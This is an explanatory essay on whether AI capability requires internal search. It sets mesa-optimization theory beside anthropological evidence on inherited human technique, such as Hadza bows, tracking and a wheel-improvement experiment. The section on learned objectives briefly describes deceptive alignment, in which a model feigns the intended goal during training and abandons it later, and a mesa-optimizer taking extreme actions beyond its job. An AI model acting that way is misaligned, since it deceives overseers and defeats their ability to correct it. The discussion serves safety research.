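# Whether inherited human know-how shows that capability can exist without internal search

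## The argument for internal search and the objection from human culture

Internal search means generating and comparing several candidate actions or plans within a system's own computation before the system acts. A chess player searches internally when she weighs three replies in her head before playing one. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, disagree about whether very capable systems have to work this way. According to one argument, training on hard tasks with many steps favours systems that search internally. Such a system needs a standard for ranking its candidates, and that standard may differ from the one its designers intended. The objection from human culture is that people smelt metal, set bones and bake bread by methods they learned from others and often cannot explain. If so much human skill rests on inherited technique, then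 perhaps great capability needs little search by whoever has it.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced most of the terms used in this dispute in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, and argued in detail that training will sometimes favour search.

### Training, heuristics and search

Modern AI systems acquire their behaviour through training rather than from rules written out by programmers. Programmers choose the layout of a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values (its parameters), and a score for its performance. A training procedure then alters the parameters to improve the score. The usual procedure, gradient descent, repeatedly calculates what small change to each parameter would improve the score and makes those changes. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward that the system earns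 by acting in an environment, such as one point for winning a game.

Hubinger and colleagues call the training procedure the "base optimizer" and the score it uses for selection the "base objective". They also call natural selection a base optimizer, whose base objective is roughly genetic fitness.

Training may produce a set of heuristics, which are rules that map a situation directly to an action without comparing alternatives, such as "brake when the car in front brakes". A large set of finely tuned heuristics can look very clever from outside. Training may also produce a network that does its own searching. Such a network is called a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is Greek for "below", as *meta* is for "above"), and the criterion it uses to rank candidates is its mesa-objective. Programmers specify the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever criterion produced good performance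 during training.

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Their example of a non-optimizer is a bottle cap. It keeps water in a bottle very well, but the designer, rather than the cap, compared ways of holding water. Good results alone are therefore no evidence of search, because the definition concerns the algorithm a system runs, not its behaviour.

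The bottle cap also shows that a thing can perform well because of comparisons made elsewhere. The dispute involves search in three places. Internal search happens inside the learner, in the network's own computation or in a person's head. Written search happens in text that a language model produces as it works, such as visible reasoning or notes, where it may write down several approaches and compare them. Outer search happens outside the learner, in a training run that tries out parameter settings, in a population whose members copy their more successful peers over generations, or in a program that engineers wrap around a model.

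A network that gives the right move in a difficult chess position may have compared several lines of play in its layers. If it is a language model, it may instead have compared them in text it wrote before answering. Or the comparison may have happened earlier, during training, leaving the network with only a rule. The move is the same in all three cases. Look-ahead, in which the network represents future moves along one line of play, is an intermediate case. It is an ingredient of search, but it is not search unless the network also compares alternatives.

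The related essay *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* distinguishes search in the world from search in a model of the world. Search in a model intuitively seems more powerful and more like the work of an agent, but both can steer the world into a small set of outcomes. Evolution does this while sampling only a relatively small part of the exponentially large space of DNA sequences.

### Why a learned objective is a safety concern

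Hubinger and colleagues see two dangers in mesa-optimizers. First, a network might run a powerful search that its programmers never intended, and might then take extreme actions, far outside its intended job, because those actions score highest. Second, even if the programmers don't mind the network searching, it may search for the wrong thing. Hubinger and colleagues call closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective the inner alignment problem. The outer problem is choosing a base objective that matches what the programmers want.

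The gap can arise even when the reward is correct. For example, an agent learns to navigate mazes and receives 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. All the doors in training happen to be red. An agent that aims for doors and one that aims for red things earn the same reward in every training maze, so their rewards don't distinguish them. In mazes with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the second agent will travel skilfully to the red objects. This kind of failure, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation despite a correct training signal, is usually called goal misgeneralization.

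Humans are the biological parallel. Evolution selected for the spread of genes, yet few people care about the frequency of their alleles in the population, and some decide to have no children. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as an "evocative analogy" and to some extent an existence proof, but they do not expect it to survive close scrutiny. Their most serious worry is deceptive alignment, in which a sufficiently capable mesa-optimizer with a different objective could learn to behave during training as if it shared the base objective, then stop pretending later.

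The agent's failure in the maze does not require search, since a crude heuristic, "head for whatever is red", would lead it astray in the same way. With search, a mesa-optimizer computes its behaviour from its mesa-objective afresh each time, so it can go on pursuing that objective by new means in situations that training never covered. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that its argument assumes search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that. Evidence that some capable system does no internal search would therefore remove one route to a dangerous objective but leave others open.

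### Long tasks and ready-made routines

Much of the appeal of search comes from the number of possible action sequences in long-horizon tasks, where early choices affect a result that comes much later. A task of 20 steps with ten options at each step has 10²⁰ possible sequences, and a computer that tried a billion every second would need more than 3,000 years to try them all.

Learning is harder when the reward is sparse, meaning that it arrives seldom and perhaps only at the end. If only one of the 10²⁰ sequences succeeds, a learner that acts at random will in practice never receive a reward, and gradient descent will have nothing to improve on. Learning is only somewhat easier when rewards do arrive. *AlphaGo, Search, and Automated AI Research*, a blog post on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, describes a game of hundreds of moves in which perhaps one move was the reason for the win. A learner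 that reinforces all of the winner's moves is then mostly reinforcing moves that did not cause the win.

AlphaGo's remedy was search. Its policy network, which outputs a choice of action from the current situation in one pass, made a first guess at the move. A separate program, Monte Carlo tree search, then explored continuations from that position and produced better preferences among the moves, and training moved the network towards those preferences. Each position the program reached therefore provided its own training target, regardless of who won the game. Training a network to give directly the answers that a compute-intensive search would have found is called amortization. The search that produced these targets was outer search because it ran in a program around the network.

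Ready-made routines can also shrink a long task, and they require no search by the person or system that faces it. Suppose the learner already has ten reliable routines, each covering five steps, so that four in a row fill the 20 steps. Instead of 20 choices among ten actions, the learner makes four choices among ten routines, and the number of possible sequences falls from 10²⁰ to 10,000. Picking out one sequence among 10²⁰ takes about 66 bits of information, or 66 successive halvings of the possibilities. Picking out one among 10,000 takes about 13 bits, so the routines supply the other 53.

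The routines supply the 53 bits only if they are good. If no chain of four routines contains the sequence that works, all 10,000 attempts fail, and the learner would have done better to keep the single steps. The 53 bits came from whatever person or process selected ten useful routines from the 100,000 possible five-step sequences. The learner may well use internal search to choose among the 10,000 remaining orders, since a patient person with a pencil could compare a few promising ones. But a further rule about which routine follows which, such as a recipe, would make even that search unnecessary.

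### Two arguments for learned search

Hubinger and colleagues give two reasons why a base optimizer might arrive at a system that searches, one based on variety in the environment and the other on compactness.

The paper's argument from variety begins with the hypothesis that reliably reaching a given level of performance always takes some minimum amount of optimization power, measured in bits, where each bit halves the space of possible policies. The base optimizer can do this work during training by tuning the network very finely, or the network can do it while running by choosing its actions carefully. The paper grants that for many systems of 2019 it was more efficient to do the work during training, because developers spent vastly more computation on training a model than on running it. Such training would produce a network of highly tuned heuristics.

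In 2019, the best programs for Go, chess and shogi used a hand-written tree search on top of learned heuristics. The paper suggested that a network trained to play chess well without a hand-written search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally, because positions branch in so many ways. A heuristic has to work in whatever situation arises, while search only has to find a good action for the current situation, even if earlier training never covered it.

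A toy model makes the trade-off explicit. Training is assumed to settle on the value of x that maximizes

(P − f(x)) / N + x

where the symbols have these meanings:

- N is the number of different situations in the environment, each of which requires a completely distinct policy.
- P is the optimization power of the base optimizer, in bits, roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- x is the optimization power, in bits, that the learned system itself applies in each situation when it runs.
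- f(x) is what the base optimizer must spend to produce a system capable of x bits of optimization. It cannot exceed P.

The base optimizer first uses f(x) of its total optimization power, P, to give the learned system the ability to search. It divides the remaining P − f(x) equally among all N situations to tune the system's behavior in advance, so each situation gets (P − f(x))/N. The learned system, by contrast, applies all x bits of its own optimization to whichever situation it is in.

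Suppose, for example, that P is 1,000 bits and f(x) is x², so that each extra bit of search ability uses more of P than the one before. The best x is then N/2, until x² uses up all of P.

| Number of situations (N) | Best x | Bits per situation with search | Bits per situation without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 500.5 | 500 |
| 10 | 5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 40 | 20 | 35 | 25 |
| 100 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 10 |

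With two situations, search adds only half a bit to 500, so training would be unlikely to produce it. With 40, the best arrangement uses 400 bits for the ability to search, which leaves 15 bits of tuning for each situation. Search adds another 20, for a total of 35 bits per situation, compared with 25 without search. With 100 situations, the limit on f(x) applies, and the best arrangement uses the entire budget for the ability to search.

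Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model rests on many questionable assumptions. One is that the cost f(x) does not depend on N. They justify this by arguing that optimization is a general algorithm that looks much the same in any environment, though they admit that this cannot be entirely true. The assumption is stronger than it appears, since a searcher also has to predict what its actions will do, and a more varied world may be harder to predict. If f rises steeply with N, the advantage in the lower rows of the table shrinks or vanishes. The assumption that every situation needs a completely distinct policy is just as important, and it is the one that human culture gives the most reason to doubt.

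The argument from compactness starts from the observation that training methods tend to favour simpler solutions. Some tasks require very complicated behaviour, and one way to store it compactly is to store a method for working it out. In the paper's example, a network has to output a path through one long maze. A general procedure for finding paths through mazes is shorter than a list of every turn, so a base optimizer with a strong enough bias towards short descriptions might produce a system that can solve all mazes, even though training contained only one.

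Evolution fits this argument rather well because it selects DNA, which shapes the brain only indirectly, rather than setting each of the brain's connections. DNA carries much less information than the finished brain contains, and this limit favors compact designs. Hubinger and colleagues note that deep learning has no such limit, since gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly.

They also note in passing that simple rules suffice for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so a base optimizer doesn't need a mesa-optimizer there, whereas human survival in the savanna "did seem to benefit from mesa-optimization". They give no evidence for the remark about humans beyond the general comparison of humans with plants and other species. Someone impressed by inherited technique will object that people in the savanna had teachers.

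### What works against search

The same paper lists several conditions under which training should produce heuristics instead. The most direct is a penalty on running time. Search is slow, so if training rewards quick answers, the base optimizer does better to work out the relevant heuristics beforehand than to leave that work to the learned system. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect a preference for fast computation to disfavour mesa-optimizers, whereas they expect a preference for short descriptions to favour them. They also speculatively conjecture that the smallest logic circuit that solves a problem, or the one with the fewest successive layers, is never a mesa-optimizer.

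Another obstacle is that training may never reach a search algorithm, however good the algorithm would be once complete. Gradient descent moves by small improvements, so it can arrive at one only along a path where performance rises more or less steadily. There may be no such path if a large part of the algorithm has to be in place before it brings any benefit.

System design and task choice also matter. A model that only stores a separate answer for each input can never be a mesa-optimizer. Developers could restrict each system to a narrow task, which keeps N small. They could also write the search themselves. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues), the forum version of the same chapter, explains that a hand-written tree search reduces the benefit of any further search the network might learn.

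Two of the factors that favor internal search apply particularly to language models. A system that can save intermediate results and return to them has more time to compute, which makes search more practical. Notes and visible reasoning can store such results, though the paper's example is a recurrent network, which passes its internal state from one step to the next. A system that has to predict people may also come to weigh decisions much as they do, with its own motives for preferring one choice to another. A model trained on human text would then acquire search by learning to predict the people who wrote it. The paper presents this as a possibility and reports no experiment on it. Published in 2019, it predicts mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than any that existed then.

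### The objection from culture

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov (2022) objected to what the argument from compactness means by "simple". The usual measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that does the job, regardless of how long that program runs. Search does very well by this measure. An extreme case is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it repeatedly until it happens to be in order. It may be the shortest sorting program, but it is too slow to use on any but very short lists.

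Human programmers like short programs because programmers' time is expensive and short programs are easy to write and understand. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts a network with a fixed number of layers and a fixed amount of memory toward the best approximate answer it can produce within those limits. Vendrov's illustrative figures are 50 serial steps and 100 million multiplications per step. Every operation such a network uses to generate and check candidates is one it could have used for a better direct policy. He concludes that training may well produce "a diffuse bundle of heuristics", or something for which people have no good intuitions.

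He lists several limits to his case. Mazes that change at random have few regularities to exploit, so a network may gain by searching. Future training methods might have a bottleneck like the genome. Shortly after publication he added two arguments by John Wentworth, a researcher who expects trained systems to learn general-purpose search. He wrote elsewhere that these arguments had moved him substantially towards Wentworth's view.

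Commenters also disagreed about whether gradient descent prefers short descriptions at all, and did not resolve the question. Vladimir Nesov argued that it does so indirectly, because simple behaviours correspond to a larger share of the possible parameter settings, so training is more likely to find one of them. Vendrov thought that gradient descent finds functions with a small norm, and that this is not the same as having a short description. The compactness argument depends on something like Nesov's view being right. Vendrov's post mostly does not address the argument from variety, which does not depend on that view.

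A commenter objected that humans would hardly have been so successful without an algorithm that searches, and asked what an algorithm without search would look like if it were anywhere near as capable as a human. Vendrov replied that he did not think search was central to what humans can do and other species cannot. He found the cultural intelligence hypothesis much more plausible. As he described it, language and the ability to mimic let people accumulate knowledge and coordinate on a massive scale, and this explains human success better than any special individual talent for thinking or optimizing. He added that he was not sure what this implied for AI.

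The idea draws on what anthropologists call cumulative culture, the build-up of techniques over generations until no individual could have devised them alone. Most of what a person can do then consists of inherited techniques, which a person learns from others instead of working them out. She may apply them expertly and still have little causal understanding, which is the ability to predict what a deliberate change to a tool or procedure will do.

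The commenter was not persuaded, and replied that culture obviously matters but so does search. The commenter argued that a bundle of heuristics could produce a printing press or a steam engine only after a long process of evolutionary trial and error had supplied the heuristics, but humans built steam engines without generations of breeding better steam-engine engineers.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that human know-how is in the genes, but it is a weaker reply to the cultural account, because culture is itself a process of trial and error, and it can proceed without waiting for a new generation. A workshop can copy a better valve within weeks of seeing it. The steam engine shows that the search took place outside the human genome. It may have taken place in the heads of engineers, in a long series of engines that people built, ran, altered and copied, or, most likely, in some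 mixture of the two. The engine's existence is not enough to establish the proportions. To do that, one would have to look at how people actually arrive at such inventions and what they understand once they have them.

The toy model's case for search depends on dividing the base optimizer's effort among N situations that have nothing in common, but inherited routines work because situations do have things in common. If the 40 situations in the table fell into two families, each served by one routine, the effort would be divided by 2 instead of 40, and the best x would drop from 20 back to 1 (assuming that recognizing the family takes no effort). The model also leaves out the optimization power that culture adds. For a human, P is natural selection and x is the individual's own thinking, and neither includes the trials of earlier generations.

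None of this settles whether people who inherit a great deal of know-how search less, since they might search more, with better material. *When does cultural transmission favour or instead substitute for general intelligence?* (2017), a commentary in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, raises this difficulty for the cultural intelligence hypothesis. The hypothesis holds that culture encourages general intelligence, yet researchers often suggest that learning from others reduces reliance on individual thought and exploration. Which happens presumably depends on the circumstances, and the commentary asks researchers to specify them. In *What Makes Us Smart*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) argue that some information processing happens above the level of the individual, in political, legal and scientific institutions that improve decisions by encouraging some ways of thinking and suppressing others.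 A court or a scientific journal compares candidates openly, but the comparison takes place among people, so it is internal search only for the institution as a whole.

### Narrow and broad meanings of "search"

Much of the disagreement under Vendrov's post was about the meaning of "search". Vendrov uses the word for a process that evaluates a number of candidates before it returns the best one, and he considers a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. His central examples are gradient descent and A*, an algorithm for finding the shortest route through a network. On realistic problems, these typically evaluate millions of candidates. A human problem-solver evaluates perhaps a few dozen directly and otherwise relies on abstraction and analogy, which Vendrov would call not very search-like.

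In the same comments, Wentworth uses "search" for any process that takes in a problem or objective from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it or scores well, and he treats the method as secondary. He regards running through possible actions one by one as a crude and wildly inefficient form of search, and points out that skilled humans spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies. Vendrov describes human thinking in almost the same words but would rather not call it search. Another participant complained that Wentworth's definition covers every way of solving problems, including a table of stored answers. Wentworth replied that it excludes methods that work only for a small number of problems.

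The difference affects how one classifies real systems. Vendrov offered AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, as an example of superhuman strategy that very likely doesn't involve evaluating many possibilities. He contrasted it with the game program AlphaZero, which considers tens of thousands of positions before a move when it runs with its tree search. He was unsure about AlphaZero's policy network on its own. The commenter who had brought up steam engines thought that this network definitely searches, and suspected that the two of them had been using different definitions. Vendrov agreed that they probably had, and explained that he had in mind a system that behaves, especially in unfamiliar situations, as if it were going through solutions. This behavioural description fits poorly with the definition in Hubinger and colleagues' paper, which defines search by a system's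 internal structure.

The broad sense of search is nearly useless for the argument from human culture. Anyone who can plan a shopping trip has a general ability to solve problems and so counts as searching, however much technique they have inherited. The narrow sense leaves open whether a person is searching at a given moment. A potter is searching if she imagines three shapes and picks one, but not if she follows her teacher's sequence of steps without considering others. The narrow sense also has a drawback, which is that a system could be formidable without counting as a searcher.

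Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control*, an essay responding to the work on mesa-optimizers, makes that last point by dividing optimization into two clusters. In selection, a typical optimization algorithm constructs a candidate, gets feedback on it, tries another, and eventually outputs one. Only the final output matters. Control is what a heat-seeking missile does. It gets one flight and cannot try a path and then undo it, so every adjustment counts and it has to use its sensors to steer well as it flies.

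A thermostat is a simple controller, and a plant is something like a very complex one, which achieves complicated results in a complicated environment with no apparent representation of a target. A guided missile may even use a simple model of the world to track its target and still calculate its course from a formula, without comparing alternatives. A chess program is both a controller, because it has to play each game well from first move to last, and a selector, because it chooses its moves by examining a great many of them. Demski remarks that the best way anyone knows to build a very powerful controller is to put a search inside it.

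The mesa-optimizer work counts only selection as optimization, which he thinks is not obviously right. He thinks systems start to resemble agents somewhere before they start to search. A powerful controller without internal selection could push the world hard in a bad direction and might be severely misaligned, though not by explicitly planning to betray its overseers. He also says the boundary between selection and control is blurred. A clever search algorithm has to choose which candidate to examine next, and because each examination takes time it cannot recover, that choice is itself a control problem.

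Vendrov accepts the division and restricts his claim accordingly. He allows that gradient descent might well select for control, even layered control with goal-directed behaviour and internal representations of outcomes. A craftsman at work fits the description of a controller at least as well as that of a searcher. He watches the material, corrects as he goes, and has a clear idea of the finished object, but he may never have considered making it any other way.

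## Hadza bow makers: skilled work with partial causal knowledge

We can't tell by watching a craftsman whether he is weighing alternatives in his head, but we can at least ask him what he knows. The Hadza, foragers in north-central Tanzania, hunt with bows they make themselves. In a 2021 study, Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood compared what skilled Hadza bow makers believe about bows with what engineers and experimenters have found. They wanted to test two explanations of human success, one of which gives individual reasoning a much larger role.

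### Two accounts of human success

In *The Cognitive Niche*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2010) attributes human success to reasoning about cause and effect. A person can work out a new trap within a lifetime, but other species can change their defences only over evolutionary time. People use mental models of the world to devise stratagems "on the fly" and adjust them when they fail, and language lets them share the results. If Pinker is right, much human competence depends on something close to internal search.

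Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) reply in *The cultural niche* that people may be cleverer than other animals, but nobody is clever enough to work out how to live in even one habitat. They argue that people manage through cumulative culture. The two accounts differ about what users know. On the cognitive account, somebody works out why a design is better and passes on that understanding with the design. On the cultural account, people may pass on some understanding too, but the design can spread and improve without it.

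Some of the best evidence for the cultural side comes from intelligent people who lacked the necessary techniques. Sir John Franklin's well-equipped expedition became stuck in the ice at King William Island in the Canadian Arctic in 1846, and everyone died in a place where the Netsilik Inuit had lived for almost a millennium. Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903, learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing and hunt seals, and survived. The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland apparently lost their older, knowledgeable members to an epidemic in the 1820s. For about 40 years they had no kayaks or bows. They remembered both but could not make them until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived around 1862. Reasoning was evidently not enough in the time these people had, but people who have the techniques may still use reasoning when they apply them.

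Neither side holds an extreme view. Pinker gives a large role to learning from others, and Derex and Boyd write that the cultural side never denied that reasoning plays a role in cumulative culture.

### Why a bow is hard to design

A bow stores the work an archer does in drawing it and passes part of that energy to the arrow. If the pull rises steadily from zero to its full value, the stored energy is

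½ × F × (D − b)

where the symbols have these meanings:

- F is the draw weight, the force that holds the string at full draw.
- D is the distance from the bow to the string at full draw.
- b is the brace height, the distance from the bow to the string at rest.

A bow with a draw weight of 300 newtons (roughly the weight of a 30-kilogram load), a full draw of 70 centimetres and a brace height of 15 centimetres stores 82.5 joules. Raising only the brace height, to 20 centimetres, reduces this to 75 joules, because the string pushes the arrow over a shorter distance. If the same share of the energy reaches the same arrow, the arrow leaves about 5% more slowly. But the string stops farther from the archer's wrist, and the bow often makes less noise, which matters when hunting animals that can hear it.

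A higher draw weight makes the arrow faster, but it demands more of the archer and of the wood. Making the limbs thicker is the obvious way to raise the draw weight, but Boyd and colleagues explain that this also increases the stress inside the bow and may cause it to break dangerously. By standard beam theory, a limb that is 10% thicker is 33% stiffer, and its surface stretches 10% more for the same curve. Making the limb 10% wider instead adds only 10% to its stiffness but doesn't increase the stretch.

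Short bows make the problem worse because they bend more sharply. The Inuit of the central Arctic had only driftwood, horn and antler, and they made short bows that were thin from front to back and wide near the centre. They also curved the limbs backward to store more energy and lashed a web of sinew to the side that stretches. A maker can't settle these features one at a time, because the best choice for each depends on the others.

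Boyd and colleagues argue that nobody has to solve this problem from scratch. They use a geometric model from the biologist R. A. Fisher, in which each design is a point in a space with one dimension for each feature. With five equally important features, a random change one-tenth as large as the distance to the best design improves the bow about 46% of the time. A change as large as that distance improves it about 16% of the time, and a change 1.5 times as large only about 4%. Because small changes help almost half the time, bows will get better if people keep copying the ones that shoot well.

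A copier may know little about which features matter. In one of their examples, a man sees that his uncle's bow shoots farther than his own, and he copies its thickness, its taper and the plait of its sinew, although only the plait made the difference. He has to notice which bow shoots farther, but he is choosing among finished bows that other people made. Most of the search is therefore outer search, in the population. Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) tested this possibility in the laboratory in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*.

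### What the bow makers could predict

Harris and Wood lived and worked with Hadza hunters for several months. According to ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies*, they interviewed 64 highly skilled bow makers, aged 15 to 77, from five camps. They asked each man to predict how small modifications to a bow would affect arrow speed or noise. For example, they asked whether the arrow would travel faster, slower or at the same speed if the bow had a higher draw weight, or if it had a greater brace height. By the formula above, a higher draw weight makes the arrow faster and a greater brace height makes it slower.

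The makers understood some of the mechanical trade-offs but not others. Some of their design choices seemed to follow cultural norms rather than aim for the best performance. Older men did not know more than younger ones, and the researchers found no evidence that some individuals knew significantly more than others. Earlier research had described socially recognized experts in hunting, honey gathering and arrow making, but a reputation for making good bows does not appear to depend on exceptional knowledge of how bows work.

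The oldest men did not know the most about how their bows work, which is some evidence that makers don't experiment much with the features they misunderstand. Over 95% of Hadza men own a bow, boys as young as three start making their own, and men are highly proficient by early adulthood. A man of 60 has had decades to notice what brace height does. If makers regularly varied such features and kept track of the results, we would expect the oldest to know the most. The evidence is not strong, because the study compared men of different ages and did not follow anyone over time. A boy of 15 may also have been making bows for ten years already and have learned most of what practice teaches.

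The absence of detectable experts deserves more caution because someone guessing among three answers is right a third of the time. These lucky guesses make it harder to tell a knowledgeable maker from an average one.

Boyd is an author of both the Hadza study and *The cultural niche*, but Harris, who worked with him on the Hadza study, said researchers should not treat the two accounts as mutually exclusive. Harris said that complete causal understanding had proved unnecessary and that makers were more likely to understand certain key aspects of their bows and arrows.

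### Comparing without understanding

The interviews measured causal understanding, but a maker can have either causal understanding or internal search without the other. He might picture two ways of tapering a limb and choose the one that looks more like his father's best bow, which is internal search even if he is wrong about what taper does to an arrow. Another maker might know that a stronger bow shoots faster and still carve the limbs to the usual thickness without considering any other.

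Verbal questions can also miss what a craftsman knows by feel. If a bow maker bends a half-finished limb, feels that one part is too stiff and shaves wood from it, he is using the relation between thickness and stiffness, whether or not he could state it. In Demski's terms, this correction is closer to control than to selection, because he is adjusting the one bow he has.

The norms are better evidence about search than the wrong answers are. Where a norm fixes a feature, the maker has no alternatives to compare, and the norm works as a heuristic. But norms seem to govern only some choices, and the interviews do not show how makers arrive at the rest.

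Still, Hadza hunters provide most of the meat in their people's diet with bows they only partly understand. When a maker cannot predict how a feature affects the bow, the feature's good design probably did not come from his own reasoning about mechanics. Harris describes the Hadza bow as "an elegant solution to an exceptionally complex optimization problem", but a living maker can make one without having solved that problem himself.

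The Hadza interviews bear on attempts to infer mental abilities from ancient tools. *Causal Cognition, Force Dynamics and Early Hunting Technologies* (Gärdenfors and Lombard, 2018) distinguishes seven grades of causal thinking and analyses the thinking that different weapons require, from stabbing spears to bows and poisoned arrows. The interviews suggest that such an analysis may be more accurate for the people who developed a weapon than for those who inherited it.

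### Tracking a particular animal

One bow can be much like the last, but every hunt is different. Hunting with poisoned arrows combines a repeatable procedure with a search that changes each time. *Direct evidence for poison use on microlithic arrowheads in Southern Africa*, a study of arrowheads some 60,000 years old, credits the hunters with procedural knowledge of how to identify, extract and apply toxic plant material, though they had no formal chemistry. A hunter could inherit all of that as a recipe. But the poison took time to weaken the animal, so he then had to find it, and he couldn't learn from a recipe where that particular animal had gone.

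In *Tracking Science*, Liebenberg (2013), who learned tracking with San hunters in the Kalahari, describes two ways of following a trail. In systematic tracking, the hunter moves from one sign to the next without going beyond the evidence. This works well in open sand but can be far too slow on hard, rocky ground. In speculative tracking, he forms a hypothesis about what the animal was doing, leaves the trail and looks for signs where the hypothesis predicts them. If he finds none, he revises it. Liebenberg says the tracker creates "an internal simulation of different possibilities", which is very nearly a definition of internal search.

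Liebenberg gives an example from his own experience near Cape Town. A caracal, a kind of wildcat, had pounced to the left, then twisted round and pounced to the right, but there were no tracks of any prey. He first thought of a mouse, then of a shrew too light to mark the wet sand. Neither satisfied him, because even a small mouse should have left claw marks, and the cat's second leap had left deep prints although it covered little ground. The next morning he thought of a bird. The cat must have jumped almost straight up to catch it in the air, which he had not known caracals could do.

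The tracker is comparing candidate explanations. They become plans when he has to decide where to go next, since each possible route for the animal gives him a different place to look.

Not all of Liebenberg's cases are so clear. The master tracker !Nam!kabe Molote once followed a wildebeest to an area where he found its prints from several previous days. He concluded that this was its feeding ground and that, since it was about midday, the animal would be resting in shade nearby, which it was. He could have reached this conclusion from two learned generalizations and one inference, and the account doesn't show that he considered any other destination. Liebenberg also relies heavily on what trackers told him and on his own introspection, and he began his research with a hunch that tracking was the origin of science. His evidence makes it very plausible that trackers search, but doesn't show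 how often they do or how many possibilities they consider.

Some of the comparing happens in conversation. Drawing on Liebenberg's work, Pinker (2021), in *Why doesn’t rationality seem to matter anymore?*, describes how San hunters dispute one another's conjectures until they agree, and how even a young man may reject an elder's. A tracker named Boroh//xao said that when the lark sings, it dries out the soil and makes the roots good to eat. Two others later told Liebenberg that Boroh//xao was wrong, because the sun dries the soil and the lark's song only signals that the season has come.

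Boroh//xao would still have dug up good roots at the right time. His error would matter only if someone tried to intervene, say by keeping larks away to stop the soil from drying. Similarly, a false or missing belief about brace height does the bow makers no harm as long as they keep to the customary height.

Pinker says that some of the reasoning in a hunt is handed down and some is improvised. He quotes the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon on Yanomamö hunters in the Amazon, who smoke armadillos out of their burrows with pieces of old termite nest and listen at the ground for movement. Once, after they had dug several holes without success, one man tied a knot in a long vine and twirled it down the burrow while the others listened for the knot. They found the armadillo at the next spot they dug. The vine looks improvised, but it may have been an old trick for difficult burrows, and we can't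 tell which from Chagnon's description.

### From using a bow to inventing one

None of the 64 men invented the bow, and the oldest evidence of bows that Liebenberg cites dates from 71,000 years ago. Their partial knowledge is therefore weak evidence of what its inventors understood. Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, gives a reason to treat the two separately when he distinguishes improving a tool that relies on a given set of physical effects from introducing a new effect. People can sharpen a wooden spear only until the point becomes too fragile, and then they need another method, such as hardening it in fire. A bow uses leverage, as a spear-thrower does, but it also stores energy in bent wood, an effect that small random changes to a spear-thrower will not add.

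People can notice a new effect by accident, as when someone drops a stick in a fire. But Derex argues that combining effects usually takes individuals time and effort, because they have to modify existing tools until the parts work together. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* makes the related point that a person who knows why a technique worked is better placed to adapt it if the usual material runs out. The Hadza interviews did not test this, because the questions were about small changes to a familiar bow.

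Even on the cultural account, somebody has to learn from the world. In the models that Boyd and colleagues describe, if copying only saves people the effort of learning for themselves, a population with copiers ends up no better adapted than one without them. Henrich and Muthukrishna point out that people have often invented the same thing independently, as with calculus and the telephone, and infer that the ingredients were already in circulation. That is a good argument against the idea of the lone genius, but each inventor may still have compared many ways of combining the ingredients.

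The kayak keel of West Greenland is one of the few traditional inventions with a recorded history. Hunters there could not use guns from their kayaks because the boat veered off course while they took aim. In 1824 a prominent hunter, Jens Reimer, tried trailing a line behind his kayak, which failed. He then fixed a half-submerged wooden plate to the stern, imitating the rudders on European ships, but it was noisy and its fastenings tended to break. Younger hunters made crude copies and hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden rudders kept the kayaks steady enough for shooting.

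Reimer had a goal and tried two solutions, one taken from a very different kind of vessel, so he probably did some of the comparing in his head. People who were only trying to copy him made the improvement that got the device to work, and hunters refined it in small steps over the next 50 years.

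## The wheel experiment: improvement across generations and what participants understood

Nobody recorded what the Greenland hunters understood about the hidden rudder as they refined it. But in a laboratory experiment, Derex and colleagues questioned 140 students in Lille, France, who took turns improving an unfamiliar wheel. The cultural niche hypothesis predicts that the wheel will get faster from one person to the next even if their understanding of it doesn't improve.

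### Making a wheel roll faster

The wheel had four spokes at right angles, each carrying a weight of about 100 grams that could sit in any of 12 positions. This gives 12⁴, or 20,736, possible arrangements. A participant chose the positions with sliders on a computer screen. An experimenter then set the weights on the real wheel and released it on a sloping track about a metre long, and the computer displayed the wheel's speed.

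The time a wheel takes to roll down depends on its moment of inertia, which is its resistance to being spun, and on the position of its centre of mass. A weight of mass m at distance r from the axle adds m × r² to the moment of inertia. The positions ran from 6.5 to about 37 centimetres from the centre, so moving a weight from the innermost to the outermost multiplies its contribution by about 33. Wheels with their weights close to the axle therefore spin up faster. If the top and right-hand weights sit farther out than the other two, the wheel is weighted toward the direction of travel and gets a better start. But moving any weight outward also adds inertia, so the fastest wheel has to balance the two effects.

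Each participant had five trials. Everyone except the first person in a chain could see the last two wheels the previous person had tried and their speeds. Participants earned more when their own wheels were fast and when the next person's first two wheels were fast, so they had a reason to pass on good wheels. The first version of the experiment had 14 chains of five people.

After the trials, each participant looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would reach the bottom first, or that there would be no difference. Five pairs differed in inertia and five in centre of mass.

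Mean speed on a participant's last trial rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth, which cut the descent from about 29 seconds to 25. The best possible wheel would have reached about 154 metres per hour, so participants achieved roughly 70% of the possible improvement over the first generation. Scores on the test of understanding went from 4.60 out of 10 to 4.47, where guessing would give 3.3.

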